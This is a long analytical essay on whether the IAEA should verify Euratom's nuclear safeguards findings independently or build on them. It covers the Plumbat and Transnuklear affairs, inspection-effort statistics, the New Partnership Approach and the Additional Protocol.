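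Hughes (1967) informed the State Department in *Soviets Continue to Denounce American Interpretation of Nonproliferation Treaty* that the Soviets were still insisting in April 1967 that the treaty name only the IAEA. To get round this, Timerbaev and Bunn worked out wording in informal talks that had states conclude agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". Euratom's members could then negotiate as a group, although the treaty never mentioned Euratom. Neither delegation had authority to propose this, so each reported the text to its capital as the other side's draft. In October 1967 the American diplomat Robert Schaetzel assured a Euratom commissioner that the wording would permit collective negotiation (Schaetzel, 1967, *Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

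The objectors had won agreement that Euratom's inspections could not replace the IAEA's, but how much the IAEA would have to do itself was left to the later talks on the Verification Agreement.

### Partnership without delegation

The question came up again when Hans Blix signed the New Partnership Approach on 28 April 1992. Under its rule of "one job, one person", an inspector from either the IAEA or Euratom could do a task for both, with quality checks for the other body. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA safeguards officials, quote Blix's June statement to the IAEA's Board in *Safeguards in the European Union*. He assumed that member states would accept "a genuine partnership" but not arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". He said the partnership had to guarantee the IAEA "access to all necessary information" and let it draw independent conclusions,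 obtain the assurance it needed and meet its own safeguards goals.

Blix ruled out handing over a task and accepting whatever came back, but he did not say that an IAEA inspector had to make every measurement. His position is too mild for him to be called self-inspection's fiercest critic. It still includes a demanding condition, because somebody has to decide which information is "necessary". If the IAEA decides, it can insist on raw data, instrument settings or a measurement of its own. If it has to negotiate each request with Euratom, the guarantee is much weaker.

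### Why a good reputation is not enough

The case for independent measurement begins with the IAEA's membership. An assurance that West Germany had diverted nothing mattered most to governments outside the Community, which had no say over the European Commission or its inspectors. In the IAEA they could question the evidence and vote. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that people generally do not see the IAEA as serving any single state's interests. Its inspectors took samples at North Korean plants that Americans almost certainly could not have visited. The IAEA was also political, and Timerbaev thought the United States and its allies had the leading role in it. The Soviet Union still preferred it to Euratom, which suggests that governments will accept findings from a body they do not control if they have a voice in it.

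A regional inspectorate may also share its members' interests. Euratom's safeguards directorate sat inside the Commission department responsible for promoting nuclear energy, and a scandal at a European plant would have embarrassed both. The IAEA has a similar conflict, because under its Statute it must promote nuclear energy as well as guard against its misuse. But Euratom's members did not all want the same thing. Ozga describes how its founders hoped to contain the rivalry between France and West Germany, and rivals have good reason to watch each other. That protection would fail if the members acted together. The Soviets feared this in 1967. Hughes noted that they objected to an American reading of the treaty that would have permitted a nuclear-armed united Western Europe.

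The argument from equal treatment applies even if no one suspects Euratom. Ozga reports that Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, protested against American support for Euratom and complained that the United States divided countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. If the IAEA relaxes its checks in one region because of that region's good reputation, it has to explain to every other region why theirs is not good enough, and any answer will look political. A defender of Euratom can reply that equal treatment means applying the same test to everyone, and that an inspectorate which passes has earned lighter checks. This is fair, but the IAEA needs evidence from outside the inspectorate to apply the test.

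Finally, a check adds no assurance if it could never contradict the record. Suppose that the IAEA looks at a Euratom figure and agrees with it. The odds that somebody has diverted material then change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement if there was a diversion) ÷ P(agreement if there was none)

If the IAEA just copies Euratom's figure, it will agree with Euratom whether or not material has been diverted, so its agreement leaves the odds of diversion unchanged. American officials faced this problem in the 1960s, when they could not compare Euratom's records with the material itself. If the IAEA instead makes a measurement that would expose a diversion half the time and never raise a false alarm, the probability of agreement is 0.5 if material has been diverted and 1 if it has not, so agreement halves the odds of diversion.

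The calculation supports a weaker requirement than some holders of the view would like. The IAEA must have a real chance of disagreeing with Euratom, but it does not have to make a second measurement. An IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom inspector weigh a can of plutonium could disagree with the result if he has some way of knowing whether the scale is sound and the can is the right one.

### The IAEA as a bank's auditor

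People often compare the IAEA to an auditor. Bunn traces the comparison to the deputy director of the American disarmament agency, who suggested it while the treaty talks were stuck. Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books periodically. Some European experts who heard the suggestion were interested, and others opposed it.

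Comparing the IAEA to a bank's auditor helps explain the case for independence. Depositors would not accept accounts that a bank had certified for itself, however honest its staff. The auditor counts some of the cash, writes directly to some of the customers and signs an opinion that the bank cannot dictate. But Euratom's supporters can use the comparison too, because the auditor does not redo every entry and relies more on the bank's own controls once those controls have passed a test.

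The comparison with a bank's auditor fits badly in several places. The plant operators, not Euratom, keep the books, and Euratom already audits them. The IAEA is closer to the auditor of a large group who uses another firm's audit of a subsidiary but still has to answer for the whole. A bank's auditor can also disregard an error that is small relative to the balance sheet, whereas a significant quantity of plutonium is the same amount however large the plant is. Bank customers notice when their money disappears, and the police can arrest a banker who falsifies accounts. The IAEA has no equivalent of either, only its Board and, beyond that, the Security Council. Finally, no one expects a bank's auditor to find a second bank that the directors have kept secret, which is roughly what the IAEA failed to do in Iraq.

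### The uranium that never reached Genoa

If Euratom's findings needed an independent check, its known failures should show what the check would have caught. The most notorious is the Plumbat affair. On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 200 tons of uranium oxide in drums stencilled "Plumbat". On 2 December it docked at Iskenderun in Turkey with an empty hold. The buyer, a small West German firm called Asmara Chemie, had said it would use the uranium as a catalyst after a company in Milan treated it. Journalists later traced the purchase to Israel's secret service, but Israel denied responsibility.

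Choosing Milan kept the sale inside the Community, so it needed no export permission from the Commission. The official who cleared it worked in Euratom's supply division and was a lawyer with no nuclear training. He checked that uranium could serve as a catalyst, but Euratom made no inquiries about Asmara. After the ship sailed, Euratom was notified of a shipment from Belgium but not of its arrival in Italy. Euratom first blamed the Milan company's silence on the Italian post, and took seven months to establish that the cargo was missing. Asmara's lawyers then refused to name their client, citing commercial confidence. The Commission kept the loss secret for nine years. By July 1977 it was public, and Hansard (1977) records a British member of Parliament asking whether anything else had gone missing.

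An IAEA measurement at Antwerp would have confirmed that the drums held 200 tons of uranium oxide. An inspector in Milan would have found no uranium, but Euratom could have learned as much from the missing receipt. The failure was in follow-up, and an outside body might have pressed for answers sooner. It might also have ended the secrecy, since the Commission would have found it harder to say nothing for nine years if the IAEA had been entitled to the same records.

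Euratom can fairly reply that the loss came more than four years before the parties signed the Verification Agreement and more than eight before it took effect. The IAEA had no role in the sale. Euratom was also in a poor state in 1968. Its member governments were at odds, its safeguards division was moving to Luxembourg, and the controls it tried to impose had little support. But even today, Euratom's monthly reports to the IAEA would not necessarily cover such a cargo, because under the IAEA's model agreement the full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, and ore concentrate is not.

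### The mislabelled drums

The Transnuklear affair came a decade after the Verification Agreement took effect, so Euratom cannot answer it in the same way. Transnuklear, a West German transport company, took low-level radioactive waste from power plants to the Belgian nuclear centre at Mol for treatment and brought it back. Nukem, a fuel company in Hanau, owned two-thirds of Transnuklear. In spring 1987 the companies discovered that Transnuklear employees had been bribing staff at power plants. In December a new manager found that drums from Mol were falsely labelled.

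Accounts of the scale differ. *A Nuclear Watergate*, a critical article published by Science for Peace in 1988, puts the illicit payments at 21 million marks and the number of illegally shipped drums at 2,438. A Nukem spokesman gave figures of about 6 million marks and 321 mislabelled drums, out of some 2,400 sent to Mol. The drum counts may be compatible if the higher one includes every drum shipped. The spokesman had an obvious interest in making the scandal look small, but the IAEA official who reviewed the affair considered his summary accurate, according to *Transnuklear/NUKEM Affair*, Denton's 1988 memorandum to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

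Some drums contained traces of plutonium. On 14 January 1988 the state government of Hesse announced that it had leads suggesting that weapons-grade uranium had been shipped to Pakistan or Libya. The main source was a newsletter editor who had no documents and did not think his leads justified an official investigation.

Euratom and the IAEA inspected the companies together that January. Denton, who visited Europe the following month, reports that the inspectors took a complete physical inventory, made extra checks of waste stores and containers, and found no significant irregularities in the handling of safeguarded material. The British government told Parliament that the inspection had produced no evidence that Euratom safeguards had failed (Hansard, 1988). In March the energy commissioner, Mosar, told a European inquiry that the Commission had found no illegal exports and that the IAEA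 had reached the same conclusion (Hansard, 1988).

He evidently thought that the IAEA's agreement would be persuasive, as one would expect if the case for independence is right. A strict critic would object that the IAEA had inspected alongside the body under suspicion. The full inventory partly answers this objection, because the inspectors checked the material itself instead of relying on earlier reports.

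Routine measurements by Euratom and the IAEA would not have exposed the false labels. Wilhelm Gmelin, Euratom's safeguards director, and Jon Jennekens, the IAEA's head of safeguards, both said that low-level waste lay outside their safeguards. Even a radiation reading might have missed the switch, since the drums gave off about as much radiation as the German waste should have. Nukem had found impurities in one batch in 1985 by taking samples. Gmelin put the plutonium at 200 milligrams, which is one forty-thousandth of a significant quantity, and said it was too dilute to recover.

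Science for Peace asks whether somebody could use waste drums to smuggle out something more valuable. Gmelin's answer about 200 milligrams does not settle this question. But the remedy would be to extend the inspections to waste, not to have IAEA inspectors repeat Euratom's measurements of fuel.

### What the European Parliament wanted changed

In January 1988 the European Parliament set up a 15-member committee of inquiry. Its remit included the Commission's safeguards duties, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Materials*. On 6 July Parliament passed a resolution on the committee's findings (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988). Parliament complained that the Commission had not used all its supervisory powers and had at first been reluctant to cooperate with the inquiry. It counted 19 installations with both military and civil uses where inspectors faced severe restrictions.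 It also found that neither national parliaments nor the Community supervised Euratom effectively.

Parliament noted that even when inspectors met their standards, the chance of detecting a diversion was no more than 90 to 95 per cent, and Fischer gave similar figures to a West German inquiry. This limit applies to safeguards techniques in general, and a 5 to 10 per cent chance of missing a diversion, if one takes place, does not mean that any material is missing. Science for Peace therefore misreads the testimony when it concludes that the European industry cannot verify the location of all its weapons-grade material.

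Parliament also referred to at least three diversions of fissile material in the Community. These were probably the three violations that Gmelin had described to the West German inquiry in April. A minister said in Hansard (1988) that none of the three involved material in Britain. Euratom checks whether companies use material as they have declared, so a breach of its rules can count as a diversion even if it has no connection to weapons. Parliament gave no details that would show whether an IAEA measurement would have revealed the diversions.

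Parliament wanted the safeguards directorate moved out of the department that promoted nuclear energy, with more inspectors, more unannounced visits and better protection against data manipulation. It urged member states to strengthen the IAEA and to have its reports name the countries and installations where safeguards had fallen short. An outside verifier that keeps those names confidential offers less protection against another failure staying secret for nine years. Yet Parliament also stressed that Euratom's inspectors were important in preventing diversions, and did not propose that the IAEA replace them.

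### The 2002 review of the Safeguards Office

The Commission later asked a group of experts to review the management of the Euratom Safeguards Office, which the directorate had become. They worked from June 2001 to February 2002 and made twelve recommendations, including that the office work more openly and thoroughly reform its operating methods. Because they were reviewing management, their report does not add a case of missing material that an IAEA measurement might have caught. Euratom's defenders can also point out that the Commission itself ordered the review.

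The experts wanted the office to make sure that operators kept correct accounts and to cooperate openly with the IAEA. But they advised it to base its objectives on Community rules, not on those of other verification regimes. That is reasonable for an inspectorate with its own treaty, but it means Euratom could do its job well and still leave out a measurement that the IAEA needs.

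## The view that the IAEA should build on Euratom's findings

Euratom's safeguards directorate and the governments that supported it accepted that the IAEA had to reach its own conclusion, but they thought it should start from Euratom's findings and use its own inspectors only where they would add something. The parties had agreed to this in principle in 1973, when they wrote into Article 31 and the Protocol that the IAEA would make full use of Euratom's system. The directorate complained that in practice the IAEA was wasting resources by sending its inspectors to accompany Euratom's.

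Britain was among the supporters of the New Partnership Approach. In November 1993 the minister Tim Eggar told Parliament that Britain attached "particular importance" to rationalising the work of the two inspectorates and would press for the approach in full (Hansard 1993). More recently, the EU's governments called Euratom "a reliable partner to the IAEA" in their *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference.

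### Why Euratom's records carry weight

Supporters of this view first point out that companies in the Community report directly to the Commission and their governments have no right to intervene, whereas in Iraq the IAEA worked from accounts kept by the government it was checking. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, argues in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that Euratom's inspectors are as independent as possible because Euratom employs them directly. They are entitled to access any place, document or person they need at any time. If a company resists, the president of the European Court of Justice must decide within three days whether to compel it to comply.

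A company that keeps false accounts also risks punishment. Between 1990 and 2006 the Commission imposed sanctions in eight cases. Seven were warnings. In the eighth, it placed ANF, a German fuel company, under administration. So few cases could mean that companies mostly obeyed or that the Commission was lenient.

Euratom also checks a great deal. In 2016, more than 130 Euratom inspectors of various nationalities made 1,167 inspections. Each year they verify the installations that hold 99.99 per cent of the material under Euratom safeguards, and the Commission checks about 9,000 accounting declarations. In 1995 Thorstensen and Chitumbo credited Euratom with more than 30 years' experience, inspectors continuously present at some plants, and the capacity to analyse samples and follow up discrepancies itself. Their praise carries some weight because they worked for the IAEA, whose independence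 was in question, but they were also defending a policy the agency had adopted.

A recent case tests the claim that the records are reliable. According to Mildenstein, IAEA inspectors using their wider access under the Additional Protocol found undeclared nuclear material at a site in a member state. The operator had earlier reported the material as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, so it no longer appeared in the accounts. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the Commission issued a warning in June 2021. Mildenstein considers the case a success for cooperation and probably not one of diversion. She may be right, but Euratom's accounts were wrong until IAEA inspectors found the material. The case therefore supports building on Euratom's findings rather than simply adopting them.

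### The review of 1991

Before 1992, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors work at plants that handled natural or low-enriched uranium. The IAEA sent as many inspectors to these plants as Euratom did. At enrichment plants, and at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies formed joint teams. These teams were meant to save effort, but according to Mildenstein's account for the Nuclear Energy Agency, they systematically duplicated it.

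In 1991 the IAEA and Euratom reviewed these arrangements and concluded that inspection in the Community was far more intensive than elsewhere. This was partly because the IAEA matched the number of inspectors Euratom sent to a uranium plant so that it could watch them. Under Article 31, a thorough regional inspectorate was supposed to reduce the IAEA's costs, but this practice meant that it raised them.

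Thorstensen and Chitumbo report that in 1990 and 1991 the IAEA spent about 3,000 person-days a year inspecting in the Community states covered by the Verification Agreement. Plants that made fuel took 60 per cent of this effort. One plant that made mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium, took 650 person-days, another took about 400, and a uranium fuel plant took 450. Together, these three plants accounted for about half of the total. Thorstensen and Chitumbo call them extreme cases, but say that the effort was much higher than such plants needed.

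The two bodies also duplicated laboratory work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in the Community, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many. On that assumption, they conclude that the two laboratories analysed more than 600 samples when about half would have been enough. That conclusion also depends on both bodies accepting the same laboratory result, which a strict defender of independent measurement would dispute. Some of the other duplication is harder to defend. For example, the IAEA and Euratom were each developing a video surveillance system for use in the same plants.

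### How far the new approach explains the savings

By 1995 the IAEA's effort in these states had fallen from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. Not all of this 60 per cent fall was a saving, because some of it had other causes.

| Where | Person-days a year, 1990–91 | Person-days a year, after | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states under the Verification Agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 | Two large facilities closed |
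| First mixed-oxide plant | about 650 | 330 | Plant not fully operating |
| Second mixed-oxide plant | about 410 | 290 | None reported |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 | None reported |

Inspection effort at the three plants fell by 825 person-days, out of a total fall of 1,800. The first mixed-oxide plant contributed 320 of the 825. The IAEA had dropped a laborious procedure there for following batches of material as the operator mixed them, but the plant was also not fully operating and would have needed less inspection anyway. The other two plants contributed 505 person-days, or 28 per cent of the total fall. The remaining 975 person-days of the total came from the two closures and from savings at other facilities, for which Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not give separate figures.

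The uranium plant in Germany provides the clearest evidence of waste. The IAEA cut its effort there by 86 per cent, mainly by making only the visits its own criteria required and sending one inspector to each interim inspection. For plants of this type, the two bodies had agreed on one full inventory a year and no more than five interim inspections. But the plant handled low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. At the second mixed-oxide plant, where the material included plutonium, the saving by 1993 was only 29 per cent. The IAEA hoped to reduce its effort there to 150 person-days once it had installed more equipment.

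### Sending inspectors where they are needed

The supporters' best argument for ending the duplication concerns the rest of the world. The IAEA has a limited number of inspectors, and one who watches a colleague weigh uranium in Germany cannot be looking at reactor fuel in a country like Iraq. The value of an extra visit in detecting diversion is roughly

chance that the state is diverting material × increase in the chance of detecting it

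Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a diversion at a European plant is one in 10,000, and that a second inspector raises the chance of detecting it from 90 to 92 per cent. The second inspector then adds 0.0001 × 0.02, or two in a million, to the chance that a diversion occurs and is detected. Suppose that in another country the chance of a diversion is one in 100, and that an extra visit raises the chance of detecting it by 20 percentage points. That visit adds 0.01 × 0.2, or two in a thousand, which is a thousand times as much.

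The weakness of this argument is that somebody has to estimate how likely each state is to cheat, and the low estimate for Europe depends partly on decades of inspections there. Ranking states by trustworthiness would also revive the old complaint about unequal treatment.

The IAEA now tries to avoid that problem by ranking the routes to a bomb. Its director general's report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), explains that staff estimate how long each state would need to complete each route, given its technical capabilities. The IAEA devotes more verification to routes that are shorter or involve more sensitive material. This makes the allocation of inspectors easier to defend, but it does not necessarily favour Europe, because a country with a large nuclear industry could complete some routes quickly, however good its reputation.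 By mid-2025 the IAEA had developed or updated verification plans based on this ranking for 45 states, and it expected to make no more visits than before in almost all of them.

Inspectors are still scarce. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, or little more than two per site. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023. The fall of 1,800 person-days in Europe in the early 1990s would be about an eighth of that, although the IAEA may count person-days and calendar days differently.

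Thorstensen and Chitumbo write that the IAEA sent the resources it saved to, for example, the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. It is unclear whether any went to Iraq. The post-war inspections there had begun almost a year before the New Partnership Approach, so they cannot have depended on it at the start.

More inspectors could still have helped in Iraq before the war. At the planned rate of one safeguarded fuel element a day, monthly visits, rather than two a year, would have revealed the diversion after about 30 of the 175 elements. Those 30 would have contained less than 6 kg of uranium-235, under a quarter of a significant quantity. Ten extra visits a year, at an assumed five person-days each, would have taken 50 person-days, about an eighth of what the IAEA later saved at the one uranium plant in Germany. But the extra visits would not have exposed undeclared sites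 such as Tarmiya.

Extra inspectors also don't help if a state refuses to cooperate. The EU told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that the IAEA had been unable to draw any conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several Iranian facilities (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). The EU said the IAEA could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium because of Iran's lack of cooperation. The argument from scarce inspectors therefore applies best to countries that would admit more of them, as the former Soviet states did.

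### Whether less inspection meant less assurance

A critic of the New Partnership Approach can object that person-days measure the effort spent on inspection, not the assurance it provides. Cutting the IAEA's effort to zero would have saved even more person-days.

Supporters can answer that the old figures did not measure assurance either. At the uranium plant, the IAEA had spent 450 person-days under an arrangement in which its inspectors mainly observed. A second observer may catch a careless reading or a mislabelled container, but two people who read the same faulty scale will make the same mistake. Removing most of the observers therefore probably reduced assurance only slightly. The two bodies lost more when they cut the number of samples, because a second laboratory that analyses its own sample can reveal an error by the first, though quality checks could preserve part of that benefit.

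Supporters also answer that the IAEA's criteria specify what its inspectors must verify and how often, so it can send fewer people and still complete every required task. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say that the IAEA continued to meet the criteria. This is better evidence than the person-days, but it is limited because an inspectorate can meet its criteria with room to spare or only just, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not estimate the chance of detecting a diversion before and after the change. The IAEA could have settled the matter by planting discrepancies in a trial and comparing how many its inspectors caught under each arrangement.

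Monitoring equipment further complicates the comparison. At one mixed-oxide plant, the IAEA and Euratom planned to replace the continuous presence of inspectors with visits of four to five days a month, using instruments to record activity between visits. Person-days of inspection would fall sharply, but monitoring would remain continuous. Assurance might even rise, provided that the IAEA could trust the instruments.

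The same question has come up again with surveillance footage. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) that a new tool has cut by 98 per cent the number of events Euratom's inspectors must review by hand, without reducing the quality of the results. That figure measures labour saved, so the claim about quality needs separate evidence of how often the tool discards an event that an inspector would have wanted to see.

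### The 2025 regulation and inspections today

Better reporting by plant operators would strengthen the case for relying on Euratom's records. In 2022 the Commission completed an evaluation of its 2005 reporting rules and found that they had worked but were gradually becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. The European Commission (2025) announced that a new regulation would apply from 6 July 2025. The regulation requires more electronic reporting and provides templates for new kinds of installation, such as underground repositories for spent fuel. Operators of some complex plants must also give Euratom design information earlier, so that inspectors can plan their measurements before the plants are built or altered.

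Some less conspicuous changes bear more directly on whether the IAEA can trust the records. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), which accompanied the proposed regulation, describes a duty on operators to give Euratom's inspectors an up-to-date electronic list of items in stock whenever they ask. Operators would also have to apply quality control to their operating records and supply copies on request. A current list makes it easier to draw a random sample from what is actually in the plant, but the operator compiles the list, so it could be incomplete.

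The Commission also proposed new definitions of several kinds of waste and of material discarded to the environment. The operator in the 2021 case had wrongly entered its material under these categories, among others. Clearer definitions may prevent honest mistakes of that kind, though probably not deliberate misreporting. The Commission proposed lighter duties for holders of small amounts, including an exemption from providing the electronic list. That seems reasonable if such holders have only about 0.01 per cent of the material.

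The two inspectorates still do much of their work together. About 60 per cent of Euratom's inspections in 2016, or roughly 700, were joint inspections with the IAEA. Nearly a tenth of Euratom's inspections that year were unannounced. Mildenstein reports 82 unannounced or short-notice inspections in 2020 and 62 in 2021. The two inspectorates carried out some of these together at the IAEA's request, and IAEA inspectors carried out others alone, without telling the Commission beforehand.

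These visits have exposed a disagreement over what partnership requires. Euratom must take part in some inspections that the IAEA announces only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on standby. In her article for the Nuclear Energy Agency, Mildenstein also urges caution about applying "one job, one person" without Euratom's involvement, because the Verification Agreement is based on cooperation. Her concern goes well beyond avoiding wasted effort. The IAEA saves effort if it may rely on Euratom, but if it could not inspect without Euratom, it would lose the visits best suited to testing whether that reliance is justified.

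## The view that searching for hidden activity matters more than repeating measurements

Defenders of independent measurement and supporters of partnership disagree mainly about who should check declared material. After Iraq, some analysts argued that the IAEA would gain more by looking for undeclared sites than by repeating Euratom's measurements at declared ones. They added that if the IAEA was confident a country had no hidden plants, it could count the declared material less strictly.

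### Where states have made weapon material

In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment judged that making sure a country had no undeclared nuclear plants was probably more important than further refining the checks at declared ones. India, Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and South Africa had all made material for their weapons programmes at undeclared plants. Only Iraq had broken a commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by doing so, since the other four were outside the treaty when they pursued their programmes.

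Inspecting declared plants may still be useful despite this record, because states may have built secret plants to avoid the inspectors at declared ones. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted this, and warned that diversion would become more attractive if safeguards at declared plants deteriorated. The history is a reason to put extra effort into searching for hidden activity, but not to withdraw inspectors from declared plants.

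The IAEA had not routinely searched for hidden activity. Roger Richter, a former inspector, told a US Senate hearing in 1981 that inspectors had to prepare themselves mentally to "ignore the many signs" of secret work next to the reactors they visited. The IAEA also sent its inspectors where there was the most nuclear material. In the mid-1990s it spent 46 per cent of its safeguards budget on Germany, Japan and Canada, which few observers thought likely to cheat.

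### Why diverted fuel needs a hidden plant

The case for looser accounting depends on what a state can do with diverted material. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, but it is mixed with uranium and highly radioactive waste, and a state needs a reprocessing plant to extract it. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment in an enrichment plant. A state without access to either kind of plant gets no closer to a bomb by diverting these materials.

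The IAEA's inspection schedule does not account for this. It is based on estimates of how long a state would take to turn each material into weapon components, and those estimates assume that all the necessary plants already exist. If the IAEA has good evidence that they do not, it can inspect less often. For example, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the IAEA might inspect spent fuel less often than every three months, perhaps with automatic monitoring of the storage pond.

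| Diverted material | Main step remaining | Estimated time if the plants exist | Case for looser accounting if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | Further enrichment | About a year | Strong |
| Spent fuel | Reprocessing | One to three months | Strong |
| Unused plutonium fuel, or compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Conversion to metal | One to three weeks | Weak |
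| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | Shaping | Seven to ten days | Almost none |

A simple calculation shows how much the IAEA would need to gain from the search. Suppose that a state must both divert spent fuel and run a secret reprocessing plant, and that the IAEA's chances of detecting the two are independent. The chance that the state escapes detection is

(1 − d) × (1 − h)

where d is the chance of detecting the diversion and h the chance of detecting the plant. For declared material, 90 per cent counts as a high probability of detection and 50 per cent as a medium one, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). With d at 90 per cent and h at an assumed 20 per cent, the state escapes 8 per cent of the time. If the IAEA lets d fall to 50 per cent, it must raise h to 84 per cent just to keep the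 chance of escape at 8 per cent. Looser accounting therefore requires a very large improvement in finding hidden plants.

The case for the search itself is stronger because a state can supply a secret plant with uranium it never declared, as Iraq intended. The declared accounts then contain no diversion to detect, and the chance of escaping detection is 1 − h, or 80 per cent in this example. Raising h to 60 per cent would halve that chance, but better measurements by Euratom or the IAEA would not change it.

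### Where the inference weakens

The argument hardly applies to material that is already fit for weapons. A state that takes separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium needs no reprocessing or enrichment plant, only a workshop that may be small. In 1990 Iraq planned to extract the uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel in a single building. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that lighter inspection would suit Japan, then the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty with a reprocessing plant producing significant quantities of plutonium. By the same reasoning, lighter inspection in Europe would suit a plant making low-enriched fuel but not one handling plutonium.

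A state could also divert spent fuel while inspections were light and build the reprocessing plant afterwards, or use one in another country. The IAEA would therefore need to be confident that the state had no access to such a plant anywhere. The Office of Technology Assessment also worried that if the IAEA let its routine inspections lapse in a country with a large nuclear industry, and a new government there wanted weapons, inspectors might struggle to re-establish strict accounts.

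Some of the evidence that a country has no hidden plants is also easy to overrate. If inspectors see nothing suspicious on a visit, that result covers only that place on that day, but outsiders may take it to mean that the country has nothing hidden. A government can also withdraw an invitation to visit, as North Korea did when the IAEA began to ask about its plutonium.

The Office of Technology Assessment described a possible bargain, based on proposals David Fischer made in 1992. A state would let inspectors go at short notice wherever they had reason to suspect undeclared material, make surprise visits to declared plants and take environmental samples where they chose. It would also report new plants at the planning stage. In return, the IAEA would reduce its routine inspections. The bargain would best suit countries such as Canada and Sweden, which had substantial nuclear industries but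 did not produce separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Programme 93+2 and environmental sampling

The IAEA was already working on a version of this bargain. In September 1992 Hans Blix asked a standing group of advisers how to detect undeclared activity without spending more. They replied in April 1993, and their suggestions included routine environmental sampling. Mayhew recounts that the IAEA then set up Programme 93+2, named for its December 1993 start and two-year mandate. The IAEA was under pressure to have results by the treaty's 1995 review conference.

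The programme combined the search for hidden activity with greater reliance on national accounting systems. Its staff studied sampling, inspections "anytime, anyplace" and new sources of information. They also considered sharing equipment with national authorities and leaving some checks, such as those on natural and depleted uranium, almost entirely to them. This would free up some of the effort needed for the search, so supporters of partnership with Euratom also had reason to welcome the programme.

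Environmental sampling works because nuclear processes leave traces on surfaces and in the surroundings. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and analysts check whether the particles collected are consistent with the processes the state has declared. If the state has declared only low-enriched uranium at a plant, a particle of highly enriched uranium found there needs explaining. The IAEA first rules out a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error and contamination from elsewhere, and then raises any remaining discrepancy with the state.

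Sampling had an early success in North Korea, where samples from plants that the IAEA was inspecting showed that the government had not revealed all its plutonium production. Mayhew calls this evidence incontrovertible. Elsewhere, field trials showed that analysts could detect coastal nuclear operations in water and sediment up to 20 kilometres away. But most experts expected sampling to be useful mainly at short range, for particular activities in a small number of countries. It might well have exposed the secret work at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already present, but they would have needed a reason to go to Tarmiya before they could take samples there.

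In June 1995 IAEA officials presented their proposals to the Board in two parts. They thought the IAEA could carry out the first part under its existing agreements but needed new legal authority for the second. A committee of member states turned the second part into the Model Additional Protocol in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. Each state could decide whether to accept the protocol, which made agreement easier but allowed states with something to hide to refuse.

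### The Additional Protocol in Europe

A state that accepts an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including the buildings on its nuclear sites, related research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of specialised equipment, its uranium mines, its exports of specified equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for an inspection. They may use this access selectively to look for undeclared activity, but not to verify every declaration routinely.

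Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states signed their protocol jointly with Euratom and the IAEA in 1998, and it entered into force in 2004. Article 2 divides the reporting between the states and the Community:

- The states report on research without nuclear material, on manufacturing, on trade in specified equipment and on their future plans.
- The Community reports on uranium mines, on uranium not yet pure enough for the full safeguards procedures and on material exempt from safeguards.
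- Both report on the buildings at nuclear sites and on certain wastes that are no longer under safeguards.

A state may entrust its own share to the Commission, and some have done so.

The division reflects Euratom's expertise in nuclear material. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may hold no uranium, so it would not appear in Euratom's accounts, however accurate they were. To learn about such workshops, the IAEA relies on what each government declares, as it does outside Europe, and on its own access. That access has also helped it check Euratom's accounts. IAEA inspectors used the protocol to find the undeclared material that led to the Commission's 2021 warning.

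### The broader conclusion

After evaluating a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may draw what it calls the broader conclusion. To do so, it must find that the state has not diverted declared material and that there are no indications of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA then reports that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If it can make only the first finding, it limits the statement to declared material.

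The second finding is about indications, so its value depends on how likely the IAEA's search was to find any. The IAEA says that before drawing the conclusion, it must carry out enough inspection work, evaluate all the relevant information it has about the state and deal with every anomaly. It draws the conclusion if it then sees nothing that it judges to be a safeguards concern. It claims only credible assurance, since absolute assurance is impossible.

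The IAEA must also draw the broader conclusion before it can apply integrated safeguards, which combine the older inspections with the new measures and reduce some of the older ones. Cost was a main reason for the reductions. Mayhew notes that member states had complained that the advisers' 1993 proposals lacked concrete savings. By 1998 the IAEA was already referring to a "relaxation of certain traditional measures on less sensitive material". The Board took note of the full scheme in 2002.

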